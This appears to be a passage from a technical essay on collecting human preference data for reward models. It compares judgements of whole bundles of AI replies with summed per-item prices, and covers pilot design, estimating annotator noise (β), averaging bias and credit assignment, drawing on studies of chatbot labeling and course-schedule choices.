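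So people can answer bundle questions about sixteen images in under two minutes with moderate agreement. But agreement doesn't measure accuracy, and both studies used only bundles of eight, so neither shows what would happen with four or thirty. Of these annotation studies, only the one by Christiano and colleagues reports trying several sizes on people, and it doesn't report accuracy for any of them.

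### Questions that need a large bundle

Some qualities can only be judged across a whole set. Arabzadeh and colleagues wanted systems that help people come up with ideas. Eight different images are more useful for this than eight variations on one good image, but ratings of single images wouldn't reveal the difference. Similarly, annotators can't notice that a chatbot tells the same anecdote twice unless they see both tellings. For qualities like these, the bundle has to be large enough for annotators to see them, even if that makes their judgments noisier.

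The other reason for size is a tradeoff between very unequal things. In the medical example, the only direct way to show that the fix (100 points) outweighs 500 small gains in writing quality (0.2 points each) is to put 500 of them in a bundle. A designer can get there indirectly by finding improvements of intermediate value:

1. Annotators are indifferent between eight better-written replies and one reply with a confusing paragraph removed, which is therefore worth 1.6 points.
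2. They are indifferent between eight removed paragraphs and one corrected date, worth 12.8 points.
3. They slightly prefer eight corrected dates, worth 102.4 points, to the medical fix.

Since 8³ is 512, the fix is worth a little less than 512 of the original gains. Each question involves nine prompts. If it takes ten questions to find the point of indifference at each of the three steps, annotators read 270 pairs of replies, which takes four and a half hours at a minute per pair. Ten direct questions with 501 prompts each would take more than 80 hours.

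However, the errors from each step multiply together. The next table shows the error in the final ratio if every step has either an independent random error of about 10% or a bias that makes its ratio 10% too low.

| Steps | Total ratio | Random error | Result of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 512 | 512 | 10% | 10% too low |
| 2 of 23 | 529 | 14% | 19% too low |
| 3 of 8 | 512 | 17% | 27% too low |
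| 9 of 2 | 512 | 30% | 61% too low |

This understates the accuracy of the chains, since people presumably judge eight items more accurately than 512. The best number of steps depends on how quickly errors grow with bundle size, but nine steps of two would make sense only if comparisons of two items were very nearly unbiased.

A chain also can't remove every kind of bias. The annotator in the earlier example, with an exponent of 0.5, gives large differences too little weight. Asked directly, this annotator values the fix at about 22 small gains. Splitting the question into steps gives ratios that multiply to the same number, so the two methods would agree perfectly even though both answers are wrong. A chain does help with errors that begin only when bundles are large, such as skipping most of the page or picturing one typical reply instead of hundreds.

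### Filling and arranging the bundles

Both bundles should contain the same number of items, because annotators who average the items' values instead of adding them can then still put the bundles in the right order. The designer can present the steps above, which weigh one item against eight, with nine prompts on each side. One bundle has the medical fix and eight plain replies, and the other has the medical error and eight polished ones. If a model refuses to answer a prompt, the refusal should stay in the bundle as an item, since leaving it out would make that bundle smaller and hide the refusal.

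Designers should remove items that appear in both bundles, because they add nothing to the difference in value and take time to read. Suppose two models give identical replies to 40 of 50 prompts, and an annotator who judges every reply with independent noise picks the better bundle 75% of the time. Removing the 40 shared replies cuts the noise variance to a fifth and raises accuracy to 93%. If the annotator already recognises the copies and ignores them, removing them only saves time. Shared items should stay if they affect the value of the others, as an earlier turn in a conversation does. If annotators are choosing a model for future use, the designer should tell them how many replies were identical, or the annotators will overestimate how much the models differ.

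The same reasoning favours bundles with few differing items even when no items are identical. Whitfill and Slocum's pairs of models, which differed on only three prompts, are an extreme case. A designer can choose prompts on which the replies differ in ways that matter, and leave out those on which two competent replies are practically interchangeable. The bundle then no longer represents ordinary use. A failure that occurs once in 200 prompts may appear once in five, so the designer has to correct for this afterwards.

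Placing the two replies to each prompt side by side lets annotators see the difference directly, without having to remember a reply from 40 pages earlier. Robotics researchers similarly match clips by starting point and goal, as in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. *STAIR* (2025) focuses on matching clips by the stage of a task they show. A clip of a robot reaching for a cup is hard to compare with one of it lifting the cup, since the second may look better only because it comes later in the task. A drawback of side-by-side pairs is that people who compare item by item may give one very large difference the wrong weight. A designer who expects such a difference could ask annotators to reread that pair before choosing.

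The designer should shuffle unrelated prompts to counter order bias and randomize which bundle goes on the left for each annotator. Layout can still draw attention to some items over others. Arabzadeh and colleagues built scores for image grids that assume people look first at the most eye-catching images. On prompts typed by real users, for the pair of systems with the clearest difference, one such score matched people's choices 63.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a version that assumed a random viewing order. The gap is small, but it is some reason to give every reply the same font, width and formatting.

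Annotators could take notes so that they don't have to rely on memory. After each prompt, they would write down which reply was better and roughly by how much, then review the notes before comparing the bundles as a whole. If the notes record only which side won, annotators may just count wins, so the notes also need to show the size of each difference, with words such as "slightly" or "dangerously". But the more exact the notes are, the more the annotator is rating single items and adding up the ratings.

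Machine-computed running totals are riskier because they may sway annotators' judgments. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) displayed each clip's total reward above it for five volunteers to use in close cases. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. This is some evidence that people can judge independently of the totals, but the study had only five volunteers, and they could easily see when a robot was clumsy. It doesn't show how annotators would treat a total displayed above fifty long replies.

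A short deadline forces annotators to skip items, so it is better to set no deadline and record how long they take. Designers shouldn't discard answers just because they were fast. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, pairs of annotators who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than pairs who agreed, perhaps because hard comparisons take longer. The story study kept the data of one very fast annotator, who was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace. A better sign of skipping would be that an annotator takes no longer over 40 replies than over ten.

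### Two bundles or a ranking of several

Ranking four bundles gives about as much information as two paired comparisons and takes about as much reading. The ranking produces six pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017) prove in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* that when each person ranks k items, the number of rankings needed to learn people's preferences falls by a factor of k, up to logarithmic factors. The reading per ranking grows in proportion to k, so the total reading stays roughly the same.

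Their model assumes that people's judgments don't get noisier as the number of options grows. That is doubtful for bundles, because people may have trouble keeping more than two groups apart, as Luo and Zhao found with circles. Annotators also can't use the side-by-side layout as easily when they rank four bundles, because each prompt has four replies and six pairwise differences. Rankings make most sense for small bundles that share a long text, such as several sets of summaries of one report, because annotators then read the report only once.

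AI judges also do worse when shown more options. *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on 266 pairs of images, showing each pair either alone or as part of a set of six. With six images shown, GPT-5.5's agreement with people's preferences between the same two images fell by 6 to 17 percentage points across four ways of asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 2 to 7 points. The people had ranked all six images together, so if anything the models should have agreed with them more when shown all six.

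## Asking about items and adding up by machine

An annotator comparing two bundles of 50 replies has to read 50 pairs of replies before giving one verdict. They could instead say, after each pair, how much better the preferred reply is, and a computer could add up the 50 numbers. The reading takes just as long, but the designer gets 50 values and can reuse them for any other bundle that contains those pairs. Using a computer also avoids the errors an annotator might make when combining the pairs, such as forgetting an early one or giving the last one extra weight. But the method works only if people can say accurately how much better one reply is than another.

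### Why votes on single prompts aren't enough

Votes say only which reply is better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that such votes can't always identify the preferred model, and their proof needs only two models and two prompts:

1. Model A gives the better reply to prompt 1, and model B gives the better reply to prompt 2. The models are otherwise identical.
2. Two developers agree on both of those judgements but weigh the prompts differently. For the first developer, A's lead on prompt 1 is worth 3 points and B's lead on prompt 2 is worth 1, so A is the better model. For the second developer the values are the other way round, so B is better.
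3. Both developers cast the same votes, A on prompt 1 and B on prompt 2. Asking them again only produces more copies of those votes.
4. An algorithm that sees identical votes picks the same model for both developers, and so picks the wrong one for one of them.

The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show how often votes pick the wrong model. The proof also assumes that votes contain no errors. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a lead from vote shares, but under this assumption vote shares give no information about it.

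In their abstract, Whitfill and Slocum apply the result to any algorithm that relies solely on ordinal comparisons, meaning judgements of which option is better, but not by how much. However, the theorem covers only comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. A bundle question is also ordinal, but it covers replies to several prompts. If we ask the two developers which model's pair of replies is better, the first chooses A and the second chooses B. Their data then differ, so step 3 of the proof fails.

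### Comparing improvements on different prompts

We could also tell the two developers apart by asking which improvement matters more, A's on prompt 1 or B's on prompt 2. This is logically the same as a bundle question with n = 2, even though it looks like an item question, because anyone who thinks A's improvement matters more should prefer A's two replies to B's.

The annotator has to compare improvements, though, not replies. Asking whether a good answer about medication is better than a good poem doesn't help a developer choose between models, because every model has to answer both prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant to the scores of all replies to one prompt doesn't change any preference between models.

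Even a perfect ranking of improvements may not be enough to tell which bundle is better. Suppose A leads by 5 points on one prompt and B leads by 3 on each of two others. B has the higher total, 6 to 5. If A led by 7 instead, A would have the higher total, but the ranking would be the same.

Having several replies to one prompt helps measure how much larger one improvement is than another. Suppose prompt 1 has a bad, a middling and a good reply. If going from bad to middling and going from middling to good are each worth as much as B's improvement on prompt 2, then going from bad to good is worth twice as much as that improvement. Building a whole scale this way takes many careful comparisons, and asking people for a number instead would be less work.

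### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to pick the better of two replies and state the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. Economists call this stated willingness to pay. The advantage of money is that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a reply rated 5 on a five-point scale isn't five times as good as one rated 1. For some of the data, labelers instead compared the improvement from the worse reply to the better one with a reference improvement worth 1.

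Five labelers, some undergraduates and the others freelancers experienced in this work, gave over 25,000 such judgements on chatbot replies. They reported that each judgement took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain vote.

The prices look sensible in the two examples that Whitfill and Slocum print. In the first, one reply to a question about data structures was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and a labeler priced the improvement to a full answer at 6.34. In the second, both replies adequately explained the term "nuclear family", and the price of the more formal one was 0.13.

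### Three prompts, and what they say about thirty

In the experiment closest to a bundle question, labelers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. They voted on each prompt and put a price on each improvement, then said which model they preferred overall. A program used either the votes or the prices to divide weight between the two models, and it was counted as correct if it gave more weight to the model the labeler preferred. Because the program set only this one weight, using the votes is equivalent to counting which model wins more prompts, and using the prices to adding them up.

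| | Cases | Adding prices was correct | Counting wins was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 401 | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| The two methods chose the same model | 353 | 90% | 90% |
| The two methods chose different models | 48 | 91.7% | 33.3% |

The percentages in the last row add up to more than 100 because either choice counts as correct if the labeler has no preference. The figures imply that this happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, the labeler agreed with the prices 32 times and with the votes 4 times. So with three prompts, people mostly weigh the differences, roughly as a sum does, rather than just counting wins.

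The experiment doesn't measure how accurate the overall judgements were, because it uses them as the standard. If labelers' prices and overall judgements were each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, they would agree about 90% of the time. Labelers had also just typed three prices, which they could easily have remembered and added up. That would raise the agreement without showing that they can judge a bundle as a whole.

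There are also reasons to expect a somewhat weaker result if the experiment is repeated. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of it and expanded the one that looked promising. Their standard errors, 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, treat the 401 cases as independent, although a small group of labelers produced them.

We can't infer from these results how well people would judge thirty prompts. Nobody can keep thirty prices in mind, and the errors people make in combining items could grow larger. If prices and overall judgements agreed less often at that size, the agreement rate wouldn't show which had become worse. The experiments with numbers and eggs suggest it would be the overall judgements.

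If the differences on each prompt follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the model with more wins also has the higher total about 84% of the time with three prompts and about 80% of the time with thirty. Counting wins is less accurate when a few differences are enormous, as in the medical example. Collecting prices is therefore worth the extra minutes mainly when the developer expects rare and serious failures.

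Whitfill and Slocum also trained one chatbot on the prices and another on votes. On new pairs of replies, the two favoured the better reply about equally often, 51.6% and 51.1% of the time. When each pair was weighted by its price, the chatbot trained on prices scored higher, at 56.7% against 52.8%. It scored lower on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. Training on prices therefore changed which improvements the chatbot learned to favour, but did not make it noticeably better at recognising good replies in general.

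### Course values and whole schedules

Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, compared the values people gave to items with their choices between bundles of five. They tested the system later called Course Match on 132 business students at Wharton. The students had ten minutes to enter values for 25 course sections and adjustments for pairs of them. Then 126 of the students chose between two schedules, up to 19 times each. The scores the computer calculated from their entries predicted 84.4% of the 1,661 choices.

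The scores were more accurate when students strongly preferred one schedule, correctly predicting 92.1% of those choices. When the scores contradicted a student's choice, the rejected schedule scored a median of 38 points higher. A single course could be worth at most 100 points, and the rejected schedule scored higher by more than that in only 2.4% of all comparisons.

In some comparisons, students chose between their own schedule and one that another student had received. When the other schedule was among the highest-scoring ones, students preferred it about 40% of the time. When it scored half as much as their own, they still preferred it about 10% of the time. Small random errors in the values would rarely outweigh such a large gap. Students may have left out courses they liked, wanted something the scores couldn't express, or answered carelessly because they knew they wouldn't receive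 the schedules they chose.

Most of the trouble came from the sizes of the values. In some comparisons, the order in which a student ranks courses is enough to predict their choice. A schedule with their 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th favourites beats one with their 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th, whatever the exact values. But the choice between the 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th and the 3rd to 7th depends on how much better the top two are than the rest. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more likely when the order wasn't enough, or 15 points after adjusting for the gap in scores. The 21-point difference implies contradiction rates of roughly 11% when the order was enough and 32% when it wasn't.

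This is a problem for anyone who wants to add up item values, because they need the sizes of the values. If order were enough to settle a comparison, they could collect rankings instead.

Other errors mattered less, or were harder to detect:

- Students hardly used the pairwise adjustments. The average student entered about one, out of 300 possible pairs, and the median student entered none. The 87 comparisons that involved an adjustment produced no more contradictions than the others.
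- Students couldn't enter a value for the shape of their week. When the lower-scoring schedule had classes on all four teaching days, or no long gaps between classes, and the other schedule lacked that feature, contradictions were 6 points more likely. This result was only marginally significant.
- Students with above-median grades contradicted themselves slightly less often, by about 4 points, which was also marginally significant.

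Budish and Kessler treat the choices between schedules as students' true preferences. But they repeated one of these choices, asking it at the start and again at the end with the schedules swapped, and 17 of the 115 students who saw it changed their answer. By the formula for repeated questions given earlier, 85% agreement means that the choices were right at most 92% of the time. If they were right 92% of the time, and errors in the scores were independent of errors in the choices, the scores must have been right about 91% of the time to agree with 84.4% of the choices. This is only a rough estimate, because the repeated question may not have been typical, but it suggests that the two methods are about equally accurate with five items.

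Errors in item values do more harm when a computer searches for the best bundle than when it scores a given one, because the search favours bundles whose items people have overrated. Course Match searches for the best bundle, and the competing auction doesn't. According to the scores, 79 students got a better schedule from Course Match and 35 got a better one from the auction. When students compared the two schedules themselves, 56 consistently chose the Course Match schedule and 42 the auction schedule. A language model trained to maximise a sum of prices would exploit pricing errors in the same way.

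### Correcting item values with a few bundle questions

While entering their values, students using Wharton's system could ask for a list of the ten schedules that scored highest. If the order looked wrong, they could change the values. Someone collecting prices for AI replies could offer the same check by showing annotators which small bundles score highest under their prices.

Soumalias and colleagues automate this correction. Their program estimates a student's preferences from the reported values, then has the student compare pairs of schedules and adjusts the estimates based on the answers. In their worked example, a student can take two of four courses but can't afford courses 1 and 2 together.

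| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Best schedule by these values | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Reported values | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| After the student prefers 1 and 4 to 2 and 4 | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After the student prefers 1 and 3 to 1 and 4 | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

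Two answers are enough to find the best schedule, although the estimated values are still wrong. The questions are also easy, because the two schedules in each question share a course, so the student only has to compare the courses that differ.

In simulations with 25 courses and 100 students, the reported values alone gave students 79.3% of the value they would have received if the system had known their preferences exactly. Ten comparisons per student raised this to 87.6%, and twenty raised it to 90.2%. Most of this gain came from the choice of questions, since ten comparisons between random schedules reached only 79.9%. The program instead picks the affordable schedule it expects the student to like best, then finds its place in a sorted list of earlier schedules by asking the student to compare them. It starts from the middle of the list, so each answer rules out about half of the remaining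 places.

These gains come entirely from simulated students. In the main results, the students make no mistakes when comparing schedules, though Soumalias and colleagues report that the gains remain high even if many answers are wrong. Soumalias and colleagues set the simulated reporting errors so that the scores would contradict about as many choices as in Budish and Kessler's experiment. If some of those contradictions came from students choosing carelessly between schedules, the simulated reports contain too many errors, and the comparisons have more of them to correct than they would in reality. A trial at a real university is left to future work.

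### Objections to prices

The labelers never paid the prices they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum reply that economics experiments have often found stated and real payments to be fairly similar. Exaggerating every price by the same factor would do no harm, because it wouldn't change which bundle has the higher total. Errors that affect small and large prices differently can change that. In the medical example, if labelers enter each 0.2-point gain as 1 because they never type anything smaller, just over 100 better-written replies will outweigh the fix, instead of just over 500.

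Prices are also hard to compare between labelers, since $5 is a larger sacrifice for some than for others. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, so that everyone's prices are equally spread out. This works if all the labelers see similar prompts. But suppose one labeler prices medical answers, with a standard deviation of $50, and another prices trivia answers, with a standard deviation of 50 cents. After the division, a typical difference between trivia answers counts as much as a typical difference between medical ones. Designers can avoid this by assigning prompts at random and having every labeler price a few of the same pairs.

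Giving more than one person the same pairs also shows how much people disagree. Only one person priced each pair in Whitfill and Slocum's training data, but they report about 67% agreement between labelers on a small separate set.

A sum also misses anything that depends on a combination of replies, such as an anecdote repeated across them. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, a system trained on prices always finds the preferred model, but they assume that value adds up across prompts and that people state their prices accurately. Adjusting the sum for pairs of replies could capture some of these effects, but 50 replies form 1,225 pairs, and Wharton's students each entered about one adjustment.

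Adding up by computer removes only the errors that people make in combining items. Random errors in the prices remain and act like the per-item noise described earlier. If these errors are as large as the spread of the true differences, averaging four people's prices for each pair raises accuracy on random bundles from 75% to 85%. Collecting several answers is easier here than with a bundle question, because the designer can divide the pairs among many annotators, so no one has to read everything.

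### Prices from AI judges

AI models can price thousands of replies cheaply. Whitfill and Slocum had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, rate how much each improvement mattered from 1 to 10. They used the ratings only to evaluate their chatbots. A developer could use such ratings in place of human prices, but a 1-to-10 scale can't represent one improvement being worth 500 times as much as another, and by Whitfill and Slocum's own argument, a 10 isn't necessarily worth ten times a 1. Asking the AI for an amount of money avoids the scale's upper limit, though the amounts may still be wrong.

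An AI model's prices may also conflict with its choices. It might price one improvement at $4 and another at $3, then pick the second when asked which matters more. The format of a question can affect the answers, as in the image study described earlier, where models agreed less with people when shown six images at once than when shown two. Before adding up a model's prices, a developer should therefore ask the same model to choose between some of the improvements it has priced, and between small bundles of them. Frequent conflicts would mean that the prices or the choices are unreliable. Prices and choices could also be consistent but wrong, so people still have to judge a sample.

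### Choosing between the two kinds of question

Measuring qualities of a whole set, such as variety among images, requires a question about the whole bundle. For unrelated replies, the choice between asking about items and asking about bundles depends mainly on the number of items. With up to about five, summed values and direct choices between bundles seem about equally accurate, so designers can use whichever is cheaper. With dozens, they should ask for the price of each improvement and add up the prices by computer, since nothing suggests that people can reliably combine that many replies.

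Combining prices with bundle questions is better than using prices alone whenever a wrong tradeoff would have serious consequences. Annotators price every pair, then answer questions about bundles of two to nine prompts. The most useful bundles are those where one side wins on more prompts but the other has the higher sum, because the answer then depends on the sizes of the prices, which people find hardest to report.

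If the bundle answers mostly match the sums, the designer can trust the sums for larger bundles. If annotators consistently give a serious error more weight than its penalty implies, the designer should raise the penalties for serious errors before adding. If the answers and sums conflict only when certain replies appear together, value isn't additive, and annotators have to judge those replies as a bundle.

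## Piloting the question and fitting a reward model

Designers can't look up how accurately annotators compare bundles of AI replies, so they have to measure it in a pilot, using bundles whose totals they already know. They use the results first to choose a bundle size, and later to turn the annotators' answers into scores for a reward model.

### Where the known totals come from

If people have already priced many pairs of replies, the designer can choose pairs whose prices add up to the gap they want. Errors in the prices accumulate like the rating errors described earlier, so for the larger bundles the designer should average several people's prices for each pair.

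The designer could instead tell annotators what everything is worth. In the calibration phase of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a known reward function, asked for feedback that followed it, and found the β that made the feedback most probable. Five questions on each of four reward functions gave a useful estimate. For chatbot replies, the instructions might say that a reply loses 10 points for a factual error and 2 for a confusing paragraph. Annotators would have to find the flaws and add up the lost points, but wouldn't have to decide how bad each flaw is. They would probably do better than on real questions, so the pilot would overestimate β.

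Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose an annotator mistakenly picks a bundle worth 2 points less than the other. With an assumed β of 0.5, the formula gives this choice a probability of 27%, which is unremarkable. With an assumed β of 2, the probability is 1.8%, and training will distort the scores to raise it.

### The questions in the pilot

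Most questions compare bundles of equal size, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 items on each side. The gap between the two bundles' total values is 4 points at every size in one arm of the pilot, and 1 point per item on each side in the other. Each annotator should answer questions of every size in a shuffled order, so that tiredness doesn't affect the large bundles more than the small ones.

The table shows the main kinds of question for bundles of four, with the value of each item in points.

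| Question | Bundle A | Bundle B | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known gap | 8, 6, 7, 5 (total 26) | 5, 7, 6, 4 (total 22) | How noisy annotators are at this size |
| The same question later, with the sides swapped | 5, 7, 6, 4 (total 22) | 8, 6, 7, 5 (total 26) | Whether errors repeat, and whether annotators favour one side |
| One bundle better on every item | 9, 8, 7, 8 (total 32) | 6, 5, 4, 5 (total 20) | How often annotators slip on an easy question |
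| Mediocre item added to one side | 8, 7, 7, 6, 3 (total 31) | 8, 8, 6, 6 (total 28) | Whether annotators add or average |

If annotators are right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they should give the same answer to a repeated question about 63% of the time. Much higher agreement would suggest that annotators have fixed habits or that the pairs vary widely in difficulty.

In the last question, someone who adds will tend to choose A, while someone who averages will tend to choose B, because its average is 7 rather than 6.2. The designer should add the mediocre reply to the left bundle half the time and to the right bundle otherwise. It takes about 200 answers to distinguish a 60% or 40% preference for the larger bundle from an even split. The question works only if the mediocre reply is worth something, so the designer should first ask a few annotators whether they would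 rather have that reply or none.

### How many answers a pilot needs

To compare accuracy at two sizes, the designer needs enough answers to tell a real difference from luck. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two accuracies. For a 5% risk of a false alarm when they are equal, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference when they are not, the standard formula for the number of answers at each size is

$$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

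For accuracies of 75% and 65%, this gives about 326 answers per size, and a slightly more cautious version gives 329, so the designer needs about 330. Telling 75% from 70% would take about 1,250, and telling 75% from 55% would take about 90.

These numbers assume independent answers. If eleven people give 30 answers each, differences between the people can look like differences between sizes. If everyone answers at every size, the designer can compare each person with themselves, which largely removes this problem.

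At a minute per pair of replies, 330 questions with bundles of 16 take 88 hours of reading. Running all five sizes in one arm takes about 170 hours. Many designers won't be able to afford this, but they can get by with fewer answers if they fit one curve to all the sizes instead of testing each size against the next. A simple choice is

$$\beta_n = \frac{\beta_1}{n^{\,g}}$$

where g is 0 for fixed noise, 0.5 for per-item noise and 1 for noise proportional to the total. With 100 answers at each of the five sizes, and accuracies between 80% and 97%, the standard error of g is about 0.08. That is enough to tell 0.5 from 1, but barely enough to tell 0.85 from 1. One arm of this smaller pilot takes about 52 hours.

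The gaps also affect how much each answer reveals. Near ties are the most informative about item scores but reveal almost nothing about β, because people split evenly on a tie whether they are careful or careless. An answer reveals most about β when the chance of a correct choice is about 92%. At 75% it reveals about half as much, and at 55% about a fortieth as much. Having two arms helps because, if noise grows with the total, large bundles with a gap of 4 points may be too hard to reveal much, while those with a gap of 16 points remain informative.

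### Estimating sensitivity at each size

The Bradley–Terry formula for sums, with a sensitivity that depends on bundle size, is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_n\left(\sum_{i \in A} r_i \,-\, \sum_{j \in B} r_j\right)}}$$

where r is the score of an item. In the pilot, the designer knows the total gap G and observes the share of correct answers, p. Solving for the sensitivity gives

$$\beta_n = \frac{1}{G}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

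Here are some made-up results.

| Arm | Bundle size | Total gap | Correct answers | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap | 1 | 4 | 96% | 0.79 |
| Fixed gap | 4 | 4 | 83% | 0.40 |
| Fixed gap | 16 | 4 | 69% | 0.20 |
| Growing gap | 1 | 1 | 69% | 0.80 |
| Growing gap | 16 | 16 | 96% | 0.20 |

Accuracy falls with bundle size in one arm and rises in the other, but both arms give the same β at each size. These annotators follow β = 0.8/√n, so their noise is per item. If the two arms had given different values of β at the same size, something besides bundle size would be affecting the noise. For example, annotators might be giving large differences too little weight, as many of Mezzadri and Woodford's participants did.

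Slips can distort the estimate of β. Suppose annotators choose the worse bundle on 2% of the questions where the other bundle is far better on every item. The designer can treat this as random guessing on 4% of all questions, since half of the guesses will be right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a fixed error probability like this as an alternative to estimating β, but a model can include both. In the last row of the table, allowing for guessing raises the estimate of β from 0.20 to 0.24.

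The same paper adds that estimating β requires a reward known in advance, because the answers alone determine only the product of β and the scores. The designer can still estimate how β changes with bundle size if the same replies appear in both small and large bundles. Setting β to 1 for single items fixes the scale of the scores, and β for larger bundles can then be estimated relative to that value. This assumes that a reply's value doesn't depend on how many other replies are in its bundle.

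### What goes wrong if β stays constant

Suppose β is 1 for single items and 0.25 for bundles of 16, but the reward model uses 1 for both. If the true gap between two bundles of 16 is 8 points, annotators pick the better one 88% of the time. A reward model fitted to that rate gives a gap of only 2 points, which is an average of 0.125 points per pair of items instead of the true 0.5.

This matters only if the dataset mixes bundle sizes. In that case, the scores of replies that appear mainly in large bundles shrink, while other scores don't. For example, one improvement might be judged only between single replies, and another only within bundles of 16 that are otherwise equally good.

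| Improvement | True value | Where annotators judged it | Share choosing it | Value that the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a date | 2 | Single replies | 88% | 2 |
| Removing a medical error | 6 | Bundles of 16 | 82% | 1.5 |

The reward model learns that the date matters more than the medical error. Collecting more answers would only reduce the uncertainty around this wrong result. The example is plausible because designers use large bundles to include rare, serious failures. Using the pilot's estimate of 0.25 for the large bundles restores the correct values.

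Ghosal and colleagues argue that researchers should estimate β separately for each type of feedback, because some types are harder to give than others. Comparing 16 replies with 16 others is so much harder than comparing two single replies that it makes sense to treat them as different types. In simulations and a study with people, fitting β improved the learned rewards even when people's errors were systematic. Fitting β can still leave such errors in place, as the next example shows.

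### What goes wrong if annotators average

Suppose one bundle contains two replies worth 10 and 9, and another contains the same two replies plus a third worth 2. The larger bundle has a higher total (21 versus 19) but a lower average (7 versus 9.5). Annotators who judge bundles by their average, as people did with the dinnerware sets, will choose the smaller one.

The Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one bundle's total score from the other's, so the two shared replies cancel and only the third reply's score remains. If annotators choose the smaller bundle 90% of the time and β is 1, the reward model gives the third reply a score of −ln 9, or about −2.2, even though that reply is worth 2 points. If the items were points made within a single answer, a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to leave out correct but minor points.

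An item's fitted score also depends on the other items in the bundle. An annotator who averages prefers {3, 3, 5} to {3, 3}, but prefers {8, 8} to {8, 8, 5}. A model that adds item scores would fit a positive score to the reply worth 5 from the first choice and a negative score from the second. If both kinds of choice were equally common and equally consistent, the fitted score would be zero. If an item's score changes sign between bundles like this, annotators may be averaging.

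Equal bundle sizes prevent this failure, but they also make it impossible to tell averaging from adding, however many questions are included. This is because constant noise in an average amounts to proportional noise in the total, as explained earlier. The pilot therefore needs the question with the mediocre item, even if the main study will use only bundles of equal size.

If the main study has to include bundles of different sizes, the designer can divide each bundle's total by its number of items raised to a power h, and estimate h from the pilot. An h of 0 means annotators add the item values, and an h of 1 means they average them. Even a small h can matter. In the example with 10, 9 and 2, annotators switch to the smaller bundle once h exceeds about 0.25. The designer uses this rule only to infer item scores from the answers, so the developer can still add up the scores afterwards if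 the total is what matters.

### Finding out which item made the difference

An annotator's choice between two bundles constrains only the difference between the bundles' total scores. If annotators reject a bundle of 16 replies because one is dangerous, training lowers all 16 scores equally, because each counts equally in the total. The scores of the 15 harmless replies recover only if those replies also appear in other bundles without the dangerous one. Working out which items led to the annotator's choice is called credit assignment.

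Here is how varied combinations solve the problem. Four replies, a, b, c and d, appear in three comparisons, and the designer infers the gaps from the shares of annotators choosing each side:

- {a, b} beats {c, d} by 6 points.
- {a, c} beats {b, d} by 2 points.
- {a, d} beats {b, c} by 4 points.

If we set the average score to zero, the only solution is 3 for a, 0 for b, −2 for c and −1 for d. Repeating the first comparison a thousand times would have measured the 6 points very precisely without determining any of the four scores.

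If each side of a comparison always contains one model's replies, model A's replies never appear in the same bundle as model B's. To learn about individual replies, the designer has to mix them, so that model A's reply to the first prompt sometimes appears with model B's reply to the second. This works for unrelated prompts but would make a conversation incoherent. A reward model that takes text as input can generalise from similar replies, so the same reply doesn't have to recur, but features such as accuracy and length still need to vary separately. If every bundle with accurate replies also has long ones, there is no way to learn from the comparisons whether annotators wanted accuracy or length.

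Card players face the same problem when they want to know how good each person is at a team game. Coyette, Modera and colleagues (2026), in *On rankings in multiplayer games*, applied the Bradley–Terry formula for sums to 300 games of whist among 17 players, who were also the researchers. Most whist games have two teams of two, and some have one player against three. Because the teams changed from game to game, the researchers could estimate each player's strength. In simulated games with known strengths, the estimates improved with more games.

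Coyette and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every player's strength can change the predictions only when the teams differ in size. Likewise, comparing bundles with equal numbers of replies can show whether one reply is worth more than another, but not whether it is worth more than nothing. They also noticed that players with few games tended to finish near the top or bottom of the rankings. A reply that appears in only two or three bundles may similarly get an extreme score by luck, so designers should use each reply about equally often or pull the scores of rarely used replies towards the average. Coyette and colleagues didn't examine how team size affects the estimates.

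They compared their method with an older one by Huang, Lin and Weng, which adds the exponentials of the scores instead of the scores, so the best item in a bundle counts for more. For example, if one bundle has scores of 3 and 0 and another has scores of 2 and 2, adding the scores gives the second bundle a 73% chance of winning, but the older method gives the first a 59% chance. The two methods ranked the whist players similarly, but could differ greatly on bundles with one outstanding reply.

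### Asking annotators to name the decisive item

Designers could try to solve credit assignment by asking annotators which reply decided their choice, though evidence from long records of AI agents' work suggests people often disagree about where something went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 computer science students read failed runs, which averaged 156 steps in the final dataset. Each annotator named the part of the system responsible and the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. Annotating a run typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

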